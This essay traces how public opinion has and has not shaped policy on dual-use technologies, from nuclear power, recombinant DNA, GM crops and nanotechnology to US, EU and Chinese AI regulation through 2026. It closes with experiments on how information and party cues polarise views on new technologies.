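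Bisconti's 2025 survey found 72 percent in favour of nuclear energy (American Nuclear Society, *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support*, 2025), 11 points above Gallup's figure for the same year. Gallup is the safer guide to the level of support, because Bisconti draws its samples from a commercial online panel and its reports advise the industry on how to make people more favourable. All the survey series show the same trend, and all show that support is not firmly held. When Bisconti showed respondents in 2025 a single chart of how reliably different power plants run, the share strongly in favour rose from 29 to 44 percent. In Gallup's polling, 53 percent opposed a plant in their own area.

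Worry about energy is the most likely cause of public support for nuclear power. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 44 percent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly supported it, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. This is a correlation, but it fits the Breakthrough Institute's finding that over several decades support has followed fears of energy shortage more closely than fears of accidents or worry about the climate. Republicans and Democrats differ less on nuclear power than on any other energy source Gallup asked about.

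Policy moved the same way. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up reactor licensing, with large majorities from both parties, and in May 2025 President Trump called for a fourfold increase in nuclear capacity by 2050. Voters can't be credited with this, because they and legislators were reading the same news about rising demand for electricity, much of it from data centres, and few Americans think about nuclear power enough to vote on it. Favourable opinion formed a permissive consensus, which removed an obstacle to these policies.

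### Recombinant DNA: the scientists' pause and the Cambridge hearings

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the danger better. Scientists largely complied. Few people outside the field had heard of the technique, so the letter was not a response to public opinion.

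In February 1975, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and that a few experiments should wait. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American biomedical research, made this approach binding on the scientists it funded.

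Writers on AI often hold up Asilomar, the best-known meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, as a model of responsible restraint, but its organisers also had an interest in acting first. Several participants, including invited lawyers, warned that outsiders would write the rules if scientists failed to. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. At that time the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a large programme to apply the new biology to weapons.

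The public became involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately hazardous genetic engineering experiments. Some of the university's own biologists objected, a local newspaper reported the dispute, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings in the summer of 1976. Eminent scientists contradicted one another in front of residents and television cameras. The city council asked the universities to suspend the riskier work for three months, later extended the pause, and appointed a review board of eight residents, most without scientific training.

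The board spent over 100 hours on the question. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards, and the council wrote this into law the following month. Unlike the federal rules, the city's law covered private companies. Several states and towns considered similar measures. Congress debated national bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, after scientists lobbied against them and new evidence suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

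Local opinion changed local rules, but the result surprised both sides. Residents who feared an epidemic got a law, which permitted the research that scientists had feared would be banned. The hearings might never have happened without the dispute inside Harvard, because residents had no other way of learning what the laboratory was for. Many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge despite the law, perhaps partly because they knew what the rules were, although being near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably attracted them more.

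### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Two decades later, food made with the same science reached supermarkets, and the governments of rich democracies responded differently. It reached Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. The first shipments of American genetically modified soybeans arrived that autumn. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, recorded falling support for modified food between 1996 and 1999.

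After approving a few genetically modified crops, the EU authorised no new ones from October 1998 until May 2004. No law required this halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. Together with other doubtful governments, they had enough votes to do so. The European Commission could have overridden them in some cases but did not. Approvals resumed after the labelling rules took effect. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had caused undue delay.

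American regulators decided in 1986 that existing agencies could handle biotechnology under existing laws, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat most genetically modified foods like any others. By 2004 modified varieties covered 85 percent of American soybean acreage. Americans were not especially keen on modified foods. Most didn't know they were eating them, and large majorities told pollsters they wanted labels. Congress did not require a national disclosure standard until July 2016, weeks after Vermont's labelling law took effect, when food companies wanted a single rule for the whole country.

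Europe and the United States therefore differed less in what people preferred than in how much they cared and who had the power to act. European shoppers had recently come to distrust assurances about food safety. British supermarkets began dropping genetically modified ingredients in 1998 and 1999, before most politicians acted, because retailers can lose customers within a week while ministers face voters only every few years. The EU's voting rules then let a minority of governments block approvals, whereas opponents in the United States needed a new law to do so.

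American officials suspected that the EU had halted approvals of modified crops to protect European farmers from imports. Protection may have made the halt easier to accept, but it explains the timing poorly, because European farmers had faced American competition for decades and the EU had approved some modified crops as recently as 1998. Public feeling after BSE explains the timing better, and institutions explain why that feeling became policy. Opposition continued after the halt ended. In 2015 the EU allowed each country to ban cultivation, and more than half did.

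### Nanotechnology: the protest that did not come

Officials and scientists had the supermarket boycotts in mind when nanotechnology arrived. In 2003 the ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The Prince of Wales also voiced unease, and the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the subject.

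*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, the July 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, rejected a general moratorium. It recommended that regulators treat familiar chemicals as new substances when manufacturers produced them as nanoparticles, that industry avoid releasing loose nanoparticles into the environment until more was known, and that the government hold a public dialogue early. In a poll for the report, 29 percent of Britons said they had heard of nanotechnology and 19 percent could offer any definition of it. The government accepted much of the advice but was slow to pay for the safety research, as its own advisers complained in 2007.

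The United States passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003, authorising about $3.7 billion over four years for five civilian agencies. The act also required regular public discussions through means such as citizens' panels, which universities later organised with federal money. This requirement was unusual for a research law. Congress was responding to an opinion it expected the public to form, largely because it remembered the opposition to genetically modified crops. The requirement didn't give the public a say over budgets, however. In March 2007 David Rejeski, director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, still called the government's efforts at public engagement weak and industry's "almost nonexistent".

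Military spending on nanotechnology went ahead with even less discussion. In 2002 the US Army gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million over five years for an Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, to develop lighter and more protective equipment. The Department of Defense remained one of the largest funders of the field, and the 2003 act did not cover its programme. Protest against military nanotechnology was rare in the United States and the army's plans met no organised resistance, so the case does not show how far public opinion could have restrained them.

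Kahan's colleague John Gastil warned in 2007 that attitudes to nanotechnology might come to divide like those on nuclear power. No such divide visibly emerged. Activists in France disrupted several meetings of a national debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, but no shop lost customers over the technology and no party campaigned against it. Regulation came piecemeal. Berkeley, California, required companies to report on their nanomaterials in 2006. Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered an ordinance in 2008, but its health department advised against one. The EU required manufacturers to list nano-sized ingredients on cosmetics from 2013.

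Maynard's explanation, that the field brought outsiders into the discussion early, is weak on its own because most people never heard of those discussions. Nanotechnology also never had a disaster. The closest was a German bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which gave around 100 people breathing trouble in 2006, but investigators concluded that it contained no nanoparticles. Nor was there a single product for people to refuse, as shoppers could refuse a genetically modified tomato. Nanoparticles are used in sunscreen, tennis rackets and computer chips, where few people notice them and many like the result. Any of these factors could explain why nanotechnology met so little public opposition, and we can't tell which did from one case.

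### Technologies nobody protested about

Case histories can show who acted first and what officials knew at the time. They are much less useful for estimating how often public opinion matters, because historians choose cases in which something happened.

Studying only the technologies that provoked protest cannot show whether protest affects policy. Suppose that ten of 100 dual-use technologies provoked protest and that governments restricted eight of those ten. A historian who studies only the ten will probably conclude that protest works. But if governments also restricted 72 of the other 90, the rate was 80 percent in both groups and protest made no difference. If they restricted only nine of the 90, protest made a very large difference.

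Of these three technologies, only nanotechnology caused little public controversy, and scholars studied it largely because they expected more. Satellite navigation is a better example. The American military built the Global Positioning System, opened it to civilians and still uses it to guide bombs, and hardly anyone has demanded limits on it. Governments can also restrict a technology without pressure from a mass movement. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, after work mainly by the Red Cross, a few campaign groups and sympathetic states.

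A researcher could start from a list of technologies, as *Democracy's Denominator* started from a list of national issues. She could draw technologies at random from the EU's export control list, then record how much protest each one met and what rules governments made for its domestic use. This list is also biased, because it leaves out technologies that officials never thought dangerous enough to control.

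## AI policy since 2023 compared with what the public wanted

Pollsters have often asked about particular AI bills and disputes while officials were still deciding them. This makes it easier to see where policy matched public opinion than it is for the 1963 nuclear test ban, for which historians have a few dozen polls.

Most Americans have wanted more regulation since 2023. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports that 72 percent wanted more regulation of the AI industry in a September 2024 YouGov poll, up 15 points in a year, and that 66 percent of Donald Trump's supporters agreed. Public Citizen campaigns against the industry and chose which polls to list, but Annenberg's 2026 figure of 68 percent is similar.

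Federal policy moved toward less regulation, although the public wanted more. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Two-thirds of his supporters wanted more AI regulation, but probably very few of them chose him because of his AI policy.

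### State laws after California's veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used for anything risky. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill.

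Polls on the bill gave opposite results depending on who paid for them. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for such laws, found 59 percent of Californians in favour and 20 percent against that July. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was lobbying against the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, after telling respondents that small startups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Few small startups could have faced such fines, because the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Most Californians probably liked the idea and knew little about the bill, so Newsom risked few votes by vetoing it.

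A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois passed a narrower law in August 2025 that bans AI systems from providing therapy.

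Lobbying seems to have affected what these laws contain more than whether states passed them. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one in May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

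Party leaders can also stop a bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved his bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Voters had other reasons to choose between the two, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning.

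### Washington's attempts to override the states

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A May poll for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had found that nearly three in five likely voters opposed the moratorium, including half of Republicans, according to Public Citizen.

The Senate was less responsive to public opinion than the margin suggests. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to the moratorium, and a compromise between two Republican senators had collapsed the day before the vote. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, was among the 99 senators who voted to remove it, though he still wanted national rules to override state ones.

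Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the attempt, found 57 percent of Americans against it and 19 percent in favour. Among Trump's voters, 43 percent were against it and 25 percent in favour, leaving about a third with no opinion. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws that conflict with them.

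In Congress, each version of the proposal to override state AI laws has been narrower than the last. The ten-year moratorium became a three-year one in a bipartisan House draft, which Roll Call covered in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats won both houses, Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

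Public opinion is one likely reason for the retreat. Another is opposition from state lawmakers, 203 of whom, from 42 states, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Industry argues that 50 sets of rules would be costly, especially for small firms. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that the head of a trade group had made this argument to a panel. Voters may not reject it, since many of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether Washington or the states should lead. They seem more certain that Congress should not cancel protections without replacing them.

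### The voluntary accord

In late September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord under which, he told reporters, the companies would "self-police". The University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely Georgia voters by telephone on October 7–15. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten, including 61 percent of Republicans, thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

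The question did not let respondents choose both. One Republican the newspaper interviewed wanted both, saying that "both of them need to be accountable". She might have accepted the accord as half of a solution.

Support for more regulation did not clearly drop between Annenberg's summer survey and ABC's mid-October poll. The thermostatic model predicts that it would have dropped if voters had counted the accord as regulation, so either few people had heard of the accord or few thought it sufficient.

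### Data centres on the ballot

Voters decided some AI policy directly, through local ballot measures on data centres. On November 3, 2026, cities and towns in nine states approved 44 restrictive measures, while the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, voted in favour of data centres, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Other counts differ slightly because they use different dates and definitions. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes advisory questions and votes on single plots of land as well as bans and size limits. Wilmington, Ohio, accounts for four of the measures because its voters rejected four separate zoning changes.

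Ohio had 21 data centre measures, more than any other state. It already had 125 local data centre moratoriums before the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Perry approved restrictions with 87 percent of the vote, and Sunbury approved a ban with 79 percent (WVXU, 2026, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*). Piqua voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier (WOWO, 2026, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*).

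These margins overstate opposition in Ohio as a whole. The 11 outright bans passed with about 73 percent of the vote on average, but an October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55 percent of adults in the state opposed a data centre in their community, and 57 percent supported legal limits on large ones. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is nearby and opponents have organised, so the towns that voted were probably more opposed than the rest of the state.

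The industry and the president both argued for data centres and lost. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credited data centres with 69,600 jobs in 2025. Trump said communities that rejected them would end up "backwards and poor". His most loyal supporters agreed with him more about AI in general than about data centres near their homes. In a CNBC poll, nearly 55 percent of people who identified with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules. Only 29 percent would support a data centre within 10 miles of home, and 40 percent would oppose one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

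These votes are poor evidence of public opinion on AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey that asked a national sample of 1,000 adults why people opposed local data centres. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A warehouse that used as much water and electricity might have met similar resistance.

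The results bind local officials, but WVXU reports that projects that already have permits will largely go ahead. The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a 2027 constitutional amendment that would ban large data centres across the state, and the incoming governor, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional moratorium.

### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats on the same day, and several news organisations reported that AI had helped them. According to the encyclopedia entry *2026 United States elections*, CNN, NBC, CBS, ABC, Fox News and the Associated Press shared a single voter survey in 2026, the Voter Poll by SSRS. Similar headlines from these outlets therefore count as one piece of evidence.

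AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But the Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which under 1 percent considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which respondents ranked AI tenth of 11 issues. These findings are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but only one the most important.

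The survey also doesn't establish how many people think AI is harmful. NBC's figure was two-thirds of voters, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Cato lists lower figures for individual states, with 58 percent in Ohio, 56 in Texas and 55 in Mississippi, and 57 percent called AI bad for society in ABC's October poll. A figure under 60 percent is the safer estimate.

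It is harder to judge whether AI won Democrats any seats. Among opponents of local data centres in the August survey, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, the survey measured only voting intentions, and some respondents may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates did. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won by about five points in a state that Trump had carried three times. But Democrats gained almost everywhere that night, and Brown might have won without the data centre issue. Politicians' beliefs about the result may matter more than its actual causes, because legislators will act accordingly if they think AI lost Republicans seats.

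### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, with some funders from competing AI companies, spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, backed candidates who wanted stricter rules and spent over $63 million by its own count. Leading the Future, whose funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules and spent at least $54 million.

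Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results, and candidates backed by Public First won 10 of 17. The difference is weak evidence of the money's effect, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers". But NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, almost twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent opposing him. The result is weak evidence either that industry money beats public opinion or that voters reject regulation.

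The industry's political spending became more cautious afterwards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics when they faced a bipartisan backlash. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's analysis of spending records found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and publicly backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

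Money may affect what Congress does more than who gets elected to it. As a Leading the Future spokesman noted after the election, most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. They also need the president's signature. Opponents of regulation need to block a bill at only one of these points, so it can fail despite broad public support.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic kept its bans on using the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

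Three polls covered the dispute within two weeks of each other. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on February 25 for the technology think tank ITIF, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Seventy-nine percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with no difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 53 percent said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, and 29 percent said they should have to give the military full access. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco 2026) reports a March 6–8 poll by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 75 percent agreed that lethal decisions need meaningful human judgment. The group's president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public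 First, which takes money from Anthropic's side. That would be a reason to doubt the group's result if ITIF's were not so similar.

In a Change Research poll of 1,541 registered voters on March 8–12, 47 percent sided with Anthropic in the dispute, 31 percent sided with Hegseth and 21 percent were unsure (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026). Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78 percent to 4 and Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62 to 14, which contradicts the report's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines".

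In ITIF's poll, 44 percent of Republicans who had heard of the dispute called a penalty necessary and 39 percent called it overreach. Change Research named Hegseth in its question, included people who had not heard of the dispute, and conducted its interviews after the designation. Any of these differences could explain the larger gap.

Republican voters thus sided with the administration in its dispute with Anthropic, but not on the underlying issue of AI-controlled weapons. Only 35 percent of Republicans in ITIF's poll wanted to develop and deploy weapons that AI controls, and 81 percent wanted a human to make the final decision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, says Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. No pollster asked whether a contractor should be able to refuse those uses, and support for Anthropic would probably have been lower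 if one had.

Public opinion had little chance to affect the outcome. Fifty-six percent of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and the Pentagon could make the decision without a vote. Courts then split over the Pentagon's two designations, which it had made under separate laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found a security risk partly because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates.

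On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. The designation remains in force, but the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

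### Chip sales to China

Pollsters have seldom asked about AI chips specifically. In 2021 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about the broader category of sensitive high-technology products, and a large majority of Americans wanted to bar US companies from selling them to China. In an AI Policy Institute poll of July 2024, 75 percent of voters in each party preferred keeping dangerous AI tools from terrorists and adversaries to moving as fast as possible on AI. Most Americans would probably oppose selling advanced chips to China, but this is an inference from answers to broader questions.

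In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Officials who supported the sales argued that selling the chips would keep China dependent on American technology. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments.

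Security arguments usually give officials a reason to set public opinion aside, as in the Anthropic case. On chips, many security specialists agreed with the probable majority of the public, but a company with access to the president still got its way. Years of polls had not persuaded legislators to act, but the political balance shifted in November because of a scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The leaders of both parties in the House then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by December 1.

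### Europe and China

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a comprehensive AI law. Its AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so alarm about chatbots did not prompt it. Still, Europeans seem to approve of its aim. In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025, 84 percent said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. But the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties after complaints from companies and some governments, with no visible public demand for a delay.

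The AI Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses. In a 2019 YouGov survey in ten European countries, nearly three-quarters of people wanted their governments to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and no such treaty exists. The exclusion does not show that European officials ignored public opinion, because national governments, not the EU, are responsible for defence. But it means voters have no say over military AI through Europe's best-known AI law.

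China, which has no competitive elections, has had rules on public generative AI services in effect since August 2023. The rules do not cover systems that developers never offer to the public. Regulators softened the first draft after public comments, mostly from companies and experts. There are too few independent polls on Chinese policy to show whether it follows public opinion.

### Civilian and military decisions compared

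| American decision | Majority view in polls | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local data centres | Against building nearby | Voters restricted them almost everywhere they were asked |
| State AI safety laws | For more regulation | Laws in California and New York, milder than first proposed |
| Override of state laws | Against | Congress has refused, and the president is pursuing it by order |
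| Federal regulation | For more | A voluntary accord and no general law |
| Limits on military use of Claude | For letting companies set them | The Pentagon penalised the company |
| Chip sales to China | Probably against | The government approved sales, and Congress is considering limits |

Policy followed opinion most closely on data centres and least closely on Claude, as one would expect if officials listen to the public more on local and civilian questions. But the federal government has also failed to regulate civilian AI, though about two-thirds of Americans want it to. Who makes the decision explains the pattern at least as well as whether the subject is military. Voters decided on data centres, and state legislatures or Congress decided the next two questions. The president or his appointees decided the rest, and Trump opposes most limits on AI.

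The two explanations are hard to separate because the American executive makes nearly all decisions about military AI, and towns do not vote on targeting software. Data centres are also more visible to the public. A resident of Trenton, Ohio, can see where one would stand, while most Americans had barely heard of the Anthropic dispute. There are also only six cases, and data centres reached the ballot because opponents had already organised.

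A vote in Congress on military AI would be a better test, because legislators who answer to voters would decide a military question. Cato, which is sceptical of most AI regulation, thinks that limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons could win support from both parties. Democrats will be four votes short of 60 in the new Senate, so a bill requiring human approval for lethal force would need Republican votes. It would also need the signature of a president whose Pentagon penalised a company for insisting on much the same requirement.

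## Why information and party loyalty divide people over new technologies

Republicans and Democrats agreed that a human should make the final decision to use lethal force, yet they took opposite sides over Anthropic, which had insisted on this in its dispute with the Pentagon. Party loyalty can evidently divide people who want much the same thing, and so can information. The best-known evidence that information can divide people comes from experiments on nanotechnology, which most participants had barely heard of.

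### The familiarity hypothesis

Early surveys found that Americans who had heard a lot about nanotechnology liked it better than those who had heard little. Many commentators concluded that everyone else would come to like it as they learned more, a prediction known as the familiarity hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a government that wants support for a new technology only has to explain it well.

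Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested the hypothesis on 1,862 American adults in December 2006. Among those who received no information, 81 percent of people familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was small, at 18 percent, and its members also worried less than other people about mad cow disease, nuclear power, private gun ownership and the internet. Knowing about nanotechnology would not explain those other attitudes, so something else about them probably explains both their lower level of worry and their interest in nanotechnology.

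Men, white people, the well educated and people with individualistic values were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. Braman and colleagues estimated that a strongly individualistic white man with a doctorate had a 63 percent chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10 percent for an African American who was average in every other respect. Individualists may have learned about nanotechnology because they already trusted industry and liked technologies of that kind.

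### What two paragraphs did

To test what happens when the other 82 percent learn more, the researchers randomly divided their sample. About 1,500 people read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 350 also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease and faster computers, and another on its possible risks, such as harm to people who breathe in nanomaterials and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale. The researchers compared separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading the information may change their answer just to look open-minded.

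The researchers used 12 statements to measure whether people leaned toward hierarchy, a preference for clear ranks and authority, or egalitarianism. Another 18 measured whether they leaned toward individualism or communitarianism, which puts the group's interests first. The researchers expected people to show *cultural cognition*, the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence of risk according to the values of one's group. An individualist who admires business finds it easier to believe that its products are safe, because admitting a danger would justify restrictions on business, while an egalitarian who blames business for inequality finds the danger easier to believe.

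The table gives average ratings on the four-point scale, where a higher number means a more favourable balance of benefits and risks.

| | No information | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| People unfamiliar with nanotechnology | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information pushed the two camps in opposite directions and did not make unfamiliar people more favourable on average, contrary to the familiarity hypothesis. This opened a gap of 0.24 points, equivalent to about one in four hierarchical individualists answering one step more favourably than their counterparts. The difference is modest, but two short paragraphs produced it.

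The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's confident tone implies. Only about 350 people read the paragraphs, so each camp may have had around 100 readers. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. And a minute's reading is a poor substitute for the years people normally take to get used to a technology, so the experiment is evidence against the familiarity hypothesis but does not disprove it.

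### Who makes the argument

The same team ran a follow-up with about 1,600 people in the summer of 2007. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) reprinted it in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*. In the first part, half of about 800 people read two opposing arguments from unnamed sources, one for suspending nanotechnology development until scientists knew more about the risks and one for continuing in the meantime.

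This stage nearly repeated the original experiment and only partly confirmed its result. The arguments widened the gap between individualists and communitarians by 0.22 points on a six-point scale. The gap between hierarchs and egalitarians grew by only 0.06 points, which could easily be due to chance. Liberals and conservatives had moved apart in the first experiment, but here both became very slightly less worried, about equally.

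Another 800 people read the same arguments attributed to fictional policy experts from major universities. Each expert had a photograph and a list of invented books. One had supposedly written *The Immigrant Invasion* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another *People Before Profit!* and *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers had checked with other participants that these details conveyed the intended values.

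When an egalitarian expert argued for suspending nanotechnology and a hierarchical expert argued for continuing it, the gap between egalitarian and hierarchical readers grew. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarians ended up more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchs. When readers were equally likely to find either kind of expert on either side, the gap almost disappeared. Swapping the experts had a weaker effect on individualists and communitarians. The gap between them narrowed but did not reverse.

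People seem to have trusted whichever expert resembled them, which is a sensible shortcut for someone who can't judge the toxicology. Kahan and his colleagues conclude that when a risk is new, the messenger matters more than a reader's own leaning. They doubt that groups would completely swap positions outside a laboratory. Real toxicologists don't publish books that announce their politics, and the 800 participants were split among several pairings of experts, so each comparison rests on few readers.

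An *elite cue* is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that people use to decide what they think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that on issues that already divide the parties, people tend to follow their own party's leaders and rely less on arguments about the issue. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen, who also worked on the nanotechnology experiments, found that participants judged a welfare scheme mainly by which party they believed supported it.

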